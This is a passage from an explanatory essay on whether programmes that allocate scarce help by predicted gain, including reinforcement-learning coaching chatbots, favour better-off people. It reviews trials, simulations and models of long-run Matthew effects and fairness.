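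The conflict with autonomy may be milder than it looks. Many people in the low-appreciation group were probably fairly positive about messages, and in most low-appreciation states a message still increased effort in the long run. A programme could also respect people's wishes by letting them decline messages, which would exclude far fewer of the people who are struggling than giving priority to the most enthusiastic would.

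Struggling people may also have seemed to gain less because they received vaguer messages. The coaches found it harder to write a message when someone had provided little information about themselves or their last activity, and people who had barely tried the activity would have had less to report. If their messages were vaguer, part of the difference in gain comes from how the coaches worked, and better information or more time per message might reduce it.

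### What the participants wanted

The policy that used the participants' weights sent fewer messages to people who would gain most and people who valued the messages most. It sent more to people who had waited a long time, people who would make little effort without help, and people with a high priority level. Largest gain was the most popular of the five aims, but participants gave 69% of their points to the other four.

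The five percentages come from a longer list of 11 principles. *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation* (Albers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, gives the average points for each principle. Some of the five aims combine several principles. Equal treatment combines choosing at random, choosing whoever has waited longest, and choosing whoever has had the fewest messages, while autonomy is a single principle.

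| Aim | Options on the list | Total weight | Average per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 2 | 30.82% | 15.4% |
| Worst-off first | 2 | 25.34% | 12.7% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 8.62% | 8.6% |
| Equal treatment | 3 | 22.18% | 7.4% |
| Personal priority | 3 | 13.04% | 4.3% |

An even split of points would have given each option about 9.1%. Autonomy came close to that, while the three equal-treatment options averaged less. Autonomy comes last in the published weights partly because it had only one option. Largest gain and worst-off first lead either way, with a fairly small gap between them.

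Even that gap may be unreliable, because participants didn't always distinguish gain from need. One person gave all 100 points to the largest increase in the chance of success, but had earlier written that the people struggling most should get the feedback.

### How far the result can be trusted

Nobody has yet run these policies with real people. The experiment gave out messages at random, and all the findings about who would get them under a learned policy come from simulation. Albers and colleagues call for a randomised trial that compares different ways of allocating messages.

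The simulations also tested the policies on a model built from the same data that the researchers used to find them. The program chose the best policy by searching that model for the highest discounted reward, so the policy was bound to do at least as well there as always messaging everyone. Its lead of 0.11 points of effort is therefore weak evidence that withholding messages helps anyone.

The data are also thin in places. Simulating what happens after a message requires 144 probabilities, one for moving from each of the 12 states to each of the 12. Only 465 samples included a message, or about three per probability. According to Albers, wherever a state had fewer than ten samples with a message, or fewer than ten without, the model used the average effort instead. The broad pattern might hold in a new sample, but the order in which states lose their messages could easily change.

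The best policy's long-run average effort of 7.08 is 23% higher than the average in the experiment, but effort rose by 10% in the simulation even when nobody got a message. The messages therefore account only for the rise from 6.32 to 7.08, or about 12%. These long-run figures are for 100 rounds, while participants had at most five sessions and users of the imagined programme would have at most nine. After one round, the average reward was 0.55 if everyone got a message and 0.53 if nobody did.

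The simulation assumes a 15% dropout rate for everyone, whatever their state and whether or not they get a message. It therefore leaves out the extra priority that a program may give to people who are more likely to stay, which may make the program look less biased towards successful users than it would be in practice.

Paying the participants may also have affected the results. The researchers told them that their pay didn't depend on how much effort they reported, but people may still have felt obliged to do the activities, which would leave less room for a message to increase their effort. Participants also rated their own effort, and someone who had just received a kind message from a coach might report more effort without trying any harder.

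The program chose different states when the researchers measured engagement by people's stated likelihood of returning instead of their effort. With no penalty, it sent messages in nine states instead of ten. The group that benefits most on one measure of engagement may therefore not benefit most on another.

The study didn't measure whether anyone stopped smoking, and evidence that the activities help is limited. In another study in the thesis, 542 daily smokers did similar activities chosen at random. Eight weeks after the last session, those who responded reported smoking less often than at the start, by about one step on an eight-point scale. That study had no comparison group, and the people who responded may have been the ones who were succeeding. The result also doesn't show that people who put more effort into the activities cut down more, which is the assumption behind maximising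 effort.

The participants were also fairly young and well educated, with an average age of 36 and more than half holding a university degree. Albers and colleagues note that older or less educated people might benefit from more support, especially if they find the technology difficult. In a programme with many such users, the people who struggle most with the chatbot might also gain most from a coach, and maximising total benefit would then favour them.

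The data and code are public, so other researchers can check some of this. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) uses the data, and data from two earlier studies by Albers's group, to examine whether large language models can help start this kind of learning.

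## Are the people who would gain most usually the better-off?

Randomised trials don't show that better-off people generally gain more from help, so maximising total benefit doesn't systematically favour them. Reminders to apply for student aid did least for the students least likely to apply, and cash payments in Kenya helped the poorest households less than average. But the mathematics tutor that Ruan and colleagues tested helped lower-scoring pupils most, and in most of the five trials that Sharma and Wilder analysed, people with worse prospects seemed to gain more. In several fields, there is too little data to tell.

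### Five trials

Sharma and Wilder took their data from trials of very different kinds of help.

| Help | Outcome | Size of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A large one-time grant to very poor households in India | Household spending | 796 households |
| A job-training programme in the US | Income in 1978 | 722 people |
| A liquorice gargle before surgery | Throat pain four hours afterwards | 236 patients |
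| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | Headache severity a year later | 401 patients |
| A kindergarten class of 13–17 pupils instead of 22–25 | Test scores | 3,712 pupils |

Nobody can observe one person's gain directly, because each person either got the help or didn't. Sharma and Wilder therefore trained models to predict everyone's outcome both with and without help. They then corrected the prediction for whichever of the two had actually happened:

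corrected outcome = predicted outcome + (actual outcome − predicted outcome) / chance of being in that group

Suppose half the pupils went into small classes, and the models predict that one pupil would score 50 in a regular class and 55 in a small one. The pupil was in a small class and scored 58, so the corrected small-class score is 55 + 3/0.5 = 61. The regular-class score stays at 50 because there is no actual result to correct it with, so the estimated gain is 11. This estimate is very unreliable for a single pupil, since the extra three points might just reflect a good day. But the average over many pupils is right as long as either the predicted scores or the chances of being in each type of class are right, and researchers know those chances in a randomised trial.

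Sharma and Wilder also predicted how badly each person would do without help, which they call *baseline risk*. A high risk means a low baseline. The worst-off generally gained more, but for job training the gain was about the same at every level of risk. The margins of error were wide in all five trials, and very little of the pattern was statistically significant.

Trials of this size were very unlikely to give a clear answer. Measuring the difference in gain between a high-risk half and a low-risk half takes four times as many people as measuring the average gain with the same precision, because each estimate uses only half the people and the errors in both affect the difference. If the difference is half as large as the average gain, detecting it takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the average gain.

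Part of the upward slope may also be an artefact. In the sore-throat and class-size trials, Sharma and Wilder trained the model of baseline risk on people who got no help, then used it to predict risk for everyone, including those same people. If the model partly memorised their results, it would have rated pupils who had a bad day as high-risk if they were in regular classes, but not if they were in small ones. The high-risk group would then contain too many unlucky pupils from regular classes, which would make small classes look especially effective for that group. The article doesn't describe any step to prevent this.

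### Choosing people by risk or by gain

Many public programmes help the people at highest risk, partly because predicting risk needs only ordinary records, while predicting how much someone would gain from help usually needs a trial. Sharma and Wilder compared choosing people by risk, by predicted gain and at random, for a planner who could help only some of the people in each trial.

Predictions of gain were mostly poor when they used the information the trials had collected about people, such as age and education. Choosing people by predicted gain clearly beat choosing them by risk only in the class-size trial. Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the margins of error overlapped in every trial.

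Sharma and Wilder also simulated a planner with much better predictions by ranking people on their corrected outcomes, which include results that a real planner wouldn't have in advance. This planner always did significantly better than one who chose by risk, but that was partly inevitable because the researchers used the same kind of corrected outcome to rank people and to measure their gains. A pupil who had a good day in a small class therefore looked like a good choice and also appeared to gain a lot. The simulation is best read as an upper limit on what better predictions could achieve.

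They then asked how much more a planner would have to care about high-risk people before choosing by risk became the better approach. They weighted each person in proportion to e^(α × rank), where rank runs from 0 for the person at lowest risk to 1 for the person at highest risk. Someone at the 75th percentile of risk therefore counts e^(α/2) times as much as someone at the 25th. This ratio is 1 when α is 0, since everyone counts equally, and about 4.5 when α is 3.

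Sharma and Wilder report 39 values of α for cases where the planner needed some extra weight to prefer choosing by risk, and 31 of those values were at least 3. They conclude that where choosing by gain works at all, only fairly extreme preferences would justify choosing by risk instead.

That conclusion depends heavily on how well the planner can predict gain. Most of the 39 values come from the simulated planner, whose advantage the method exaggerates. With realistic predictions, choosing by risk did at least as well as choosing by predicted gain for the grants and the gargle, even when everyone counted equally, so no extra weight was needed. For class sizes, the ratio ranged from about 1.3 to 12, depending on how much of the data the researchers had selectively dropped. They dropped between 5% and 40% to imitate the bias in records that don't come from a trial.

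If gain rises with risk in most of these trials, choosing people by gain would mostly favour the worst-off. The planner's list would still differ from a list of the people at highest risk, because people at the same risk can gain very different amounts.

### Reminders for student aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a case where the worst-off clearly gained least. Community-college students in New York must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students got extra texts and emails about renewing, with practical tips and warnings about losing money. The messages raised the share who applied by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

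Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the colleges had sent the reminders to only half the students.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | A half |
| Those with the highest gain, according to a flexible machine-learning model | 68% |
| Those with the highest gain, according to a simple formula based on their chance of applying anyway | 75% |

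The figures imply that a reminder raised the chance of applying by about four percentage points in the half of students least likely to apply, and by about nine points in the other half. Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most was therefore worse than choosing students at random.

The simple formula assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. The odds are the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying. If the reminder multiplies them by 1.35, a student with a 50% chance of applying goes from odds of 1 to odds of 1.35, which is a chance of about 57%. A student who starts at 10% rises only to about 13%, and one who starts at 90% only to about 92%. Students who could go either way therefore gain most, and those who are almost certain to apply, or almost certain not to, gain little.

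In this trial, the best order was to start with students who had a middling chance of applying and leave those least likely to apply until last. Only 37% applied on time without a reminder, so a student with a 50% chance was already doing better than average. The same formula would favour the worst-off in a population where most students had a 90% chance of applying and a few had a 60% chance, because those few would gain most. For outcomes that either happen or don't, a designer therefore needs to know how common success already is before guessing whom the program will favour.

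The reminders did less for students who had already left college, many of whom may have had less use for aid the following year. So the students who gained least weren't necessarily people who struggled with forms.

A reminder is also a weak kind of help. Athey and colleagues suggest that it works best for people who are already close to applying. An adviser who sat down with students to fill in the form might do more for those at the bottom, but the trial didn't test that.

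### Cash for poor households in Kenya

In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly paid about $1,000, three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, analysed 4,749 households that qualified, in villages that got the money and villages that didn't. They used 16 facts about each household from before the payments to predict how well it would do without the money and how much it would gain from it. They then compared the half they predicted would be poorest with the half they predicted would gain most.

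Without the payment, the poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most from it. The payment raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half.

The poorest half gained less than average in consumption, assets and income, which suggests that better-off households gain more. For consumption and assets, predicted gains also rose with how well a household would have done anyway, though for income this relationship was much weaker. The difference in gain between the poorest half and the group selected for its large gains doesn't by itself show that better-off households gain more, because that group should gain more even if gain has nothing to do with poverty.

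Household size predicted both poverty and gain far better than anything else. Larger households were better off per person and also gained more. But Haushofer and colleagues measured poverty per person and gain per household, and every household got the same payment. Suppose a household of three gains $240 and a household of six gains 64% more, or about $394. Each member of the larger household then gains about $66, compared with $80 in the smaller one. Whether the better-off gain more can therefore depend on whether gains are measured per household or per person. A planner who adds up everyone's consumption would still pay the larger household, because the same payment adds more to the total there.

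The same problem arises with food. There was some evidence that poorer households gained more on an index of food security based on questions such as how often people skipped meals. Haushofer and colleagues point out that this index behaves like a per-person measure. Better-off households again gained more when the measure was the total amount of food a household consumed.

The households that gained most had more working-age adults, while the heads of the poorest households were more often very young or old. Those that gained most were also more likely to have borrowed money in the past year and to have had a loan application turned down, which suggests that they had something to invest in but too little credit. The poorest households may have lacked the people or the opportunities to turn a payment into lasting income. But everyone in the study was poor enough to qualify, so "better-off"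 here means better off than other households with thatched roofs.

The statistical method mattered too. Simpler methods tried by Haushofer and colleagues picked out somewhat poorer households and greatly overestimated their gains. The researchers compare this to a known bias that makes people with bad outcomes appear to gain more than they do. This bias works in the same direction as the possible artefact in Sharma and Wilder's results.

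The 2022 paper concluded that giving money only to the poorest was generally unattractive, even for a planner who strongly prefers equality. In the final version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) make an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive".

### Blood pressure and other medical care

Doctors usually give priority to patients at high risk. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) argues for giving priority to the patients who would benefit most, and describes an analysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive treatment for high blood pressure. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) of at least 130 lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 9.36 points for treating everyone with a predicted benefit above zero. The results were similar when the researchers measured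 risk with a cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure.

The larger figure, 9.36 percentage points, seems too high. Across the whole trial, intensive treatment cut the risk by 25%. A 25% cut would equal 9.36 percentage points only if about 37% of the people treated would otherwise have developed cardiovascular disease. Some patients may respond much more strongly than average, but a rule that picks people by their estimated benefit also picks people whose benefit the model has overestimated, which could explain part of the difference.

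Even if the figure is right, it shows only that blood pressure poorly predicts who gains. That could be true if the people who gain most are spread evenly across all levels of risk, so the figure doesn't show that healthier people gain more.

Who gains most can depend on which outcome is measured, as in the stop-smoking simulations. Inoue describes two analyses of an experiment in Oregon with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Insurance lowered blood pressure mainly among people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care, but it reduced depression most among older people with extensive physical or mental illness. The people with low spending may not have been better off. They may have spent little because they were healthy or because they couldn't afford a doctor, which is Inoue's interpretation.

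Other teams have used predicted gain to ration human support. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. Community health workers, pharmacists and therapists contacted patients to help with medicines, appointments and problems such as housing. Every clinic limited this outreach to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of an emergency or hospital visit. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking those patients by how much outreach was predicted to reduce such visits, while the others kept ranking them by risk.

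Over the next four months, the clinics that ranked by gain had 92 fewer emergency and hospital visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the trend in the other clinics, with a margin of error from 72 to 113. The outreach staff didn't know which method had produced their lists. But managers chose which clinics would switch, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The research team also included staff of Waymark, the company that provides the outreach and earns money when visits fall.

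The overall reduction of 92 visits per 1,000 patient-months is also a little puzzling, because only 2,845 patients had any contact with the outreach team. The reduction among them was 208, so if the whole effect came through these patients, the average across everyone would be about 64. The margins of error are wide enough for the gap to be due to chance, but the clinics may also have differed in some other way.

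If the result holds up, risk is a poor guide to how much someone would gain from help, even among people who are all at high risk. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who is very likely to need more hospital care but can't yet benefit from a health worker's call. Someone who has just started taking insulin may be at lower risk and benefit much more. A programme can also restrict help to the worst-off and then choose among them by gain, as the clinics did.

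### What people have to do with the help

People who start out better off seem most likely to gain more when they have to act on the help and the help does little to make that easier. A reminder helps only students who then fill in the form, and a cash payment leads to lasting income only if the household has something to invest in. Smokers also have to act on a coach's message, which may be why confident smokers had priority in the simulations by Albers and colleagues. The gain may still shrink near the top, as it did for students who were almost certain to apply.

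Better-off people seem more likely to gain less than others when the help directly removes part of a problem, because people with a small problem have little to remove. In the sore-throat trial, a patient whose pain would have been 1 on the 0-to-7 scale without the gargle could improve by only one point, however well it worked. A pupil who already understands a topic can't learn much more about it from a tutor, which may explain why the mathematics tutor helped lower-scoring pupils most.

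But having room to improve doesn't guarantee a gain. Schools and universities often use software to identify students who are likely to fail or drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as mixed. A randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found little or no effect. Correctly identifying these pupils may achieve nothing if the school has no effective help to offer them.

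Nobody yet knows whether the better-off or the worst-off gain more from job training, blood-pressure treatment or outreach to Medicaid patients. The job-training trial was too small to detect a moderate difference, and the two medical studies tested whether risk predicts gain well, not whether people at high or low risk gain more. The designers of a new coaching programme would not know either. They could find out by giving help at random for a while, as Albers and colleagues did, but they would probably need many more people than the 679 in that analysis.

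## Does an early advantage grow over time?

An early advantage grows when people who are ahead gain more from help and people who are behind lose more without it. Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) proved in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* that always helping whoever would gain most right now can then produce less total welfare in the long run than always helping the worst-off. This result requires enough help to keep anyone's welfare from declining over time. Picking the largest immediate gain does worse because it ignores later effects. A program that maximised the same total over a long enough period would avoid this mistake, but that period may be much longer than such programs usually plan for.

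### Where the Matthew effect comes from

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "Matthew effect" in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Harriet Zuckerman had interviewed Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that lesser-known people made at the same time. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he repeated an earlier admission that Zuckerman should have been a co-author because he had used so much of her material.

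Credit leads to a growing advantage when it brings something that helps with future work. Merton pointed out that recognition gets scientists better facilities, which help them do more work that earns recognition. In the later article, he wrote that the gap between these scientists and their peers widens until other processes dampen it, and he warned against extrapolating from a short spell of rapid growth.

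A program that allocates help could create a similar cycle. For example, a message might make Alice more confident. Her confidence makes the next message more useful to her, so the program sends her that one too.

### A gap that widens and a gap that lasts

Suppose Alice's effort score is 7 and Bob's is 3, and both rise by 0.5 a round. The gap stays at 4, so Alice's advantage lasts but doesn't grow. If Bob's score rises by only 0.3 a round, the gap reaches 5 after five rounds.

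The answer can also depend on how we measure the gap. In *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, the opening chapter of a 2010 book, Daniel Rigney imagines two people who put $1,000 and $100 in a bank at 10% interest. After ten years they have $2,594 and $259. The richer person still has ten times as much, but the difference has grown from $900 to $2,335. Rigney calls this a *relative* Matthew effect because both people get richer, whereas in an *absolute* one the poorer person gets poorer.

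A programme that only checks whether each user is improving would miss a relative Matthew effect, in which the gap between users widens. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, distinguish how one person changes over time from whether the gap between people widens. The gap between two people can widen while both improve, both decline, or one improves and the other declines.

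A widening gap between Alice and Bob isn't enough to show a Matthew effect, because Alice may learn faster for reasons unrelated to her lead. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give some people an early advantage at random and see whether it grows.

### A model of help and decline

Wu and colleagues model a planner who can help M out of N people at each step. On average, a person's welfare, U, rises by f(U) if they get help and falls by g(U) if they don't. The gain from help is f(U) + g(U), because someone who gets help also avoids the loss.

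Two assumptions build the Matthew effect into the model. As welfare rises, the gain from receiving help, f, rises or stays the same, while the loss from going without it, g, falls or stays the same. Both f and g have upper and lower limits, which are the same for everyone.

The planner can help the people with the lowest welfare, the highest welfare, or the largest immediate gain. Wu and colleagues call the first policy Rawlsian and the other two utilitarian. Radner and Rothschild studied similar rules in 1975 for dividing a manager's effort among projects. They called helping the lowest "putting out fires" and helping the highest "staying with a winner".

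Wu and colleagues also assume, for the policy that picks the largest gain, that f + g rises with welfare. If the gain fell as welfare rose, this policy would favour the worst-off.

Which policy does better in the long run depends on how much help there is. The *survival condition* requires that:

M × lowest f > (N − M) × highest g

A planner who keeps helping the worst-off can raise everyone's welfare without limit if the people who get help gain more in total than everyone else loses, even when help does the least good it ever does and going without does the most harm.

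The *ruin condition* is the opposite extreme:

M × highest f < (N − M) × lowest g

Here the losses outweigh the gains even in the best case, so total welfare falls whatever the planner does.

### An example with ten people

Suppose the planner can help two of ten people. For people doing badly, f is 5 and g is 1. For people doing well, f is 8 and g is 0.5. The survival condition holds, because two people gaining 5 each outweigh eight people losing 1 each. Two of the ten start out doing well and the other eight badly.

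| Who gets help | Average change in the first step | Average change per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| The two with the largest gain | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The two with the lowest welfare | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Two people chosen at random | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A planner who picks the largest gain helps the same two people every time. They each rise by 8 a step while the other eight each fall by 1, so the average change per step is (16 − 8) / 10 = 0.8.

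Helping the people who are doing worst produces a smaller average gain at first. Two people who are doing badly rise by 5 each, six others like them fall by 1 each, and the two who are doing well fall by 0.5 each, for an average gain of 0.3. But the planner keeps helping whoever has fallen behind, so eventually everyone does well enough that help raises them by 8 and going without lowers them by only 0.5. The average gain is then (16 − 4) / 10 = 1.2, and because people take turns being helped, everyone grows at that rate.

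Both policies end up helping people who rise by 8. The long-run difference of 0.4 comes entirely from the people who don't get help. They fall by 1 a step under one policy and by 0.5 under the other.

Wu and colleagues proved that choosing at random also reaches 1.2 in the long run, although in their simulations it got there more slowly when the planner could help only one person at a time. Varying who gets help can therefore be enough to reach the higher total, even without putting the worst-off first.

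A planner that always helps the pair of people with the largest gain will almost certainly end up helping the same pair forever. If ten people start out identical, chance can decide which two keep getting help while the other eight get none. Each time the planner switches to a new pair, there is at least some probability, p, that it will never switch again, because the pair's welfare tends to rise while everyone else's tends to fall. The probability that it switches more than m times is therefore at most (1 − p)^m. If p is 0.1, this limit is about 12% for 20 switches and 0.5% for 50.

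### Why the order reverses when help is too scarce

Now suppose that people who are doing badly lose 4 when they go without help and people who are doing well lose 3, with f unchanged. Two people can gain at most 16 between them, while the other eight lose at least 24, so the ruin condition holds.

Helping the lowest now makes everyone sink together, to the level where help raises a person by only 5 and going without lowers them by 4. The average change is (10 − 32) / 10 = −2.2 a step. Helping those who would gain most keeps two people rising by 8 while eight fall by 4, for an average of (16 − 32) / 10 = −1.6. Concentrating help gives the better total because it goes to people who still gain more from it. Someone who cares most about the worst-off might still prefer to spread it, since everyone would fall by 2.2 a step on average, instead of eight people falling by 4.

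Which policy gives the higher total can change again if the planner can help more people. With these values of f and g, the ruin condition holds when the planner can help one or two people, and the survival condition holds when it can help five or more. Neither holds for three or four, and Wu and colleagues leave those cases to future work. Cutting a coach's hours could therefore change that ranking.

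How g (the loss without help) varies with welfare matters more than how f (the gain with help) does. Wu and colleagues simulated nine combinations under the survival condition. Where people who were doing badly lost most without help, helping those with the lowest welfare gave the best long-run total, sometimes tied with one or more utilitarian policies. Where everyone lost the same amount, all the policies tied. Where people who were doing well lost most, only utilitarian policies gave the best total. A designer would therefore need to know how quickly people at different levels of welfare lose it without help. A trial that reports only the difference between people with and without help can't show this, because it measures f + g.

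Gains can also peak in the middle, as they did with the student-aid reminders. In 2020, Austria introduced a system that offered the most support to job seekers with middling chances of finding work, which Wu and colleagues describe as a move towards a more utilitarian view. In a version of the model with such a peak, people far below it get no help, sink further, and become even less likely to get any. The theorem is weaker in this case, showing only that the Rawlsian policy has some chance of doing at least as well.

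### The simulation with US incomes

Wu and colleagues also ran the model with starting incomes from a US Census Bureau survey of 39,720 people. They combined the respondents into 206 simulated people, with about 200 respondents in each, and let the planner help either one or ten simulated people at each step.

The utilitarian policies led for the first few hundred steps, but the Rawlsian ones then overtook them and stayed ahead until the simulation ended at 6,000 steps. If a step were a month, 300 steps would be 25 years, which is longer than most programmes and far longer than most trials.

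The simulation uses real data only for the starting incomes. The researchers generated f and g and chose their limits to satisfy the survival condition, so the results show how the model behaves but not how American incomes change. The condition is also hard to meet when help is this scarce. If the planner can help only one person out of 206, a single round of help must raise that person's welfare by more than 205 times what anyone else could lose. If the planner can help ten people, the gain must be more than about 20 times that loss.

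When the researchers let the limits on f and g differ from person to person, helping whoever was doing worst still tended to work best in the long run, as long as people didn't differ too much. This approach did better when people who were doing badly lost much more without help than people who were doing well.

### Is the total to blame?

In Wu and colleagues' model, a "utilitarian" planner picks the largest gain at each step and ignores what happens afterwards. A reinforcement learning program that plans ahead can also count later effects.

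In the ten-person example with survival, no policy can raise average welfare by more than 1.2 a step, because at best two people each gain 8 and the other eight each lose 0.5. Helping the worst-off reaches that maximum, so a utilitarian who wants to maximise long-run growth could also choose it. The theorem is therefore an argument against short-sightedness rather than against adding up everyone's welfare.

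A far-sighted utilitarian still wouldn't care about the worst-off for their own sake. Once everyone in the example is doing well, who gets help doesn't affect the total, as long as nobody falls back to the state where going without help means a loss of 1. The planner would help Bob until he was out of danger, but would then have no reason to bring him level with Alice.

A program's discount factor determines how far ahead it plans. With a factor of 0.85, a steady reward that lasts forever counts as much as about seven undiscounted rounds of the same reward, since 1 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7.

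Seven rounds can be far too few. Suppose that in the survival example the eight people doing badly start at a welfare of 0, the other two start at 80, and anyone at 30 or above counts as doing well. The policy of helping the lowest raises the eight by an average of 0.5 a step, so they need about 60 steps to reach 30. By then, the group's total is about 300 points behind what picking the largest gain would have produced. It then catches up by 4 points a step and takes the lead at around step 140.

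A program with a discount factor of 0.85 would give almost no weight to that later lead, because it counts a reward 60 steps away at about 0.006% of its value. Of the two policies, it would choose the one that picks the largest gain. The discount factor would have to be about 0.99 before the program preferred helping the lowest. (This is the same whether the reward is each person's welfare or the change in it.)

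Raising the discount factor isn't always enough, because the algorithm must also predict what will happen that far ahead. Albers and colleagues observed people for at most five sessions, too few to reveal a decline that takes dozens of rounds. Wu and colleagues' model also assumes that nobody leaves, whereas people stay in the imagined stop-smoking programme for about five sessions on average, so a policy that takes 60 sessions to produce a benefit wouldn't help them.

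The model may not fit that programme for two other reasons. It assumes that people decline without help, but in the simulations by Albers and colleagues, average effort rose even when nobody got messages. Welfare in the model can also rise or fall without limit, whereas effort scores stop at 10, so users who are behind may eventually catch up.

### When a short wait is enough

Helping people who are behind can also bring benefits quickly. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) simulates a college that wants as many successful students as possible. It can admit 15% of applicants, and 30% of applicants belong to a disadvantaged group. Both groups have the same innate ability, but social bias reduces the disadvantaged applicants' chance of success. The model multiplies that chance by a bias factor, where 1 means no bias.

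In one version, successful applicants act as role models for later ones from the same group:

next bias factor = 0.7 + 0.3 × (disadvantaged group's admission rate / 15%)

The factor can't go above 1. For a college with 1,000 applicants and a starting factor of 0.8, the formulas give these results for two possible policies:

| Policy | Successful students in the first year | Successful students in each later year |
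|---|---|---|
| Admit whoever is most likely to succeed | 134 | 134 |
| Admit 15% of each group | 130 | 139 |

If the college admits the applicants most likely to succeed, it takes only three or four disadvantaged applicants in the first year. The bias then gets worse, and the college takes none from the second year on. Admitting 15% of each group produces about four fewer successful students in the first year, but it removes the bias and produces about five more every year after that. Admitting equal shares therefore gives the greater total benefit at any discount factor above about 0.42, and 0.85 is well above that.

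Segal and colleagues trained policies with different discount factors to maximise the number of successful students, with no fairness requirement. Policies trained with higher discount factors were fairer when measured over one step, but produced fewer successful students. When measured over 150 steps, they were fairer and also produced more successful students. The number of successful students differed by at most a few per cent either way.

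However, the program didn't always help the disadvantaged group. With severe bias and a low discount factor of 0.2, the best policy admitted nobody from that group, because later rewards counted too little to make up for the initial losses from breaking the cycle.

The policy also depended on how the bias worked. In another version of the model, admitted students from the disadvantaged group reinforce a stereotype of incompetence if they do worse than others. In that version, the program set a higher admission threshold for that group to reduce future bias. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find this unfair whatever its later effects. A coach's messages could pose a similar problem if they made struggling users feel singled out.

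In practice, nobody knows the rule that governs the bias, so a program has to learn it. Segal and colleagues tried several ways of handling this uncertainty, again with a discount factor of 0.2. The methods that produced more successful students weren't always fairer.

### What other simulations add

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, tested programs that decide whom to accept, for example for a loan, from two groups of people who respond to those decisions. In one environment, programs that optimised only for immediate results accepted many people at the start, which brought early successes but made people less likely to qualify later. The reinforcement learning program gave up some early successes, and the share of qualified people rose in both groups.

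In a simulation that used real census data, one short-sighted program received a penalty for accepting the two groups at different rates, but the difference still grew over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) calls it a central finding of the field that making each round fair may not make the whole period fair, and can even harm the disadvantaged group. The review of earlier work in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

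Total benefit and equality can still conflict when a program plans ahead. When Yin and colleagues gave one of their far-sighted programs an extra incentive to reduce the gap between groups, the gap shrank faster but the program's total losses rose. Segal and colleagues found no such conflict over 150 steps, but they compared programs with different discount factors and didn't set any of them to prioritise fairness.

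More recent simulations also give mixed results. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) gives conditions under which fairness almost certainly requires no loss of utility if people are selected for how much they will improve instead of for their immediate success. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes similar benefits from giving up short-term performance on content recommendation platforms.

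Earlier simulations had found long-term harm only from a program that had to give both groups equal opportunity at each decision. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a program that maximised utility did just as much harm. The new simulations also show that when a program meets its fairness requirement and the requirement stops affecting its choices, it can go back to maximising profit, and the bias it acquired early on can grow again. Requirements on people's outcomes worked best because they kept counteracting the gap between the groups when it began to reopen.

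All these populations are simulated, and the researchers chose how the people in them respond. The results show that a far-sighted program can narrow a gap that a short-sighted one would widen, but not how often that choice arises in real programmes. Yin and colleagues note that only deployment on real people could truly validate their approach, which might be hard to justify ethically.

### Does this happen to real people?

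The evidence that advantages accumulate is stronger for economic resources than for health. Willson, Shuey and Elder (2007), in *Cumulative Advantage Processes as Mechanisms of Inequality in Life Course Health*, describe the evidence for economic resources as consistent. Earlier studies of health had disagreed, and the paper's own analysis of a long-running US survey gave only cautious support. What a coaching programme tries to change is closer to health than to income, so growing income gaps are a poor guide to what would happen in such a programme.

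Science, the field Merton studied, provides a small example. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby wrote two articles together and published them back to back in the same journal. The one with Lewontin as senior author received about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby as senior author about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to Lewontin's being better known among the geneticists who read the articles. However, Hubby's article described a method, while Lewontin's reported the results of applying it to natural populations, and those results may have interested more people.

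The most relevant evidence for coaching comes from the experiment by Albers and colleagues, and it is mixed. The delayed effect of messages suggests that an early message may give someone a lasting advantage. But if one message provides most of the benefit, a person who has had one gains less from the next, and a program that maximises total benefit should move on to somebody else. That would stop the cycle in Wu and colleagues' model, where help never becomes less useful with repetition.

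The program would need a record of who had already received a message, though. The 12 states in the original stop-smoking policy don't include this, so the program could keep sending messages to the same confident people after the messages had stopped helping them.

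## Do recommender systems favour the users they already serve well?

Recommender systems choose which songs, videos or products to show each person. They often serve people with mainstream tastes better than people with niche ones, but in some datasets the reverse is true, and most of the gaps are modest. There is less evidence on whether they serve frequent users better than occasional ones.

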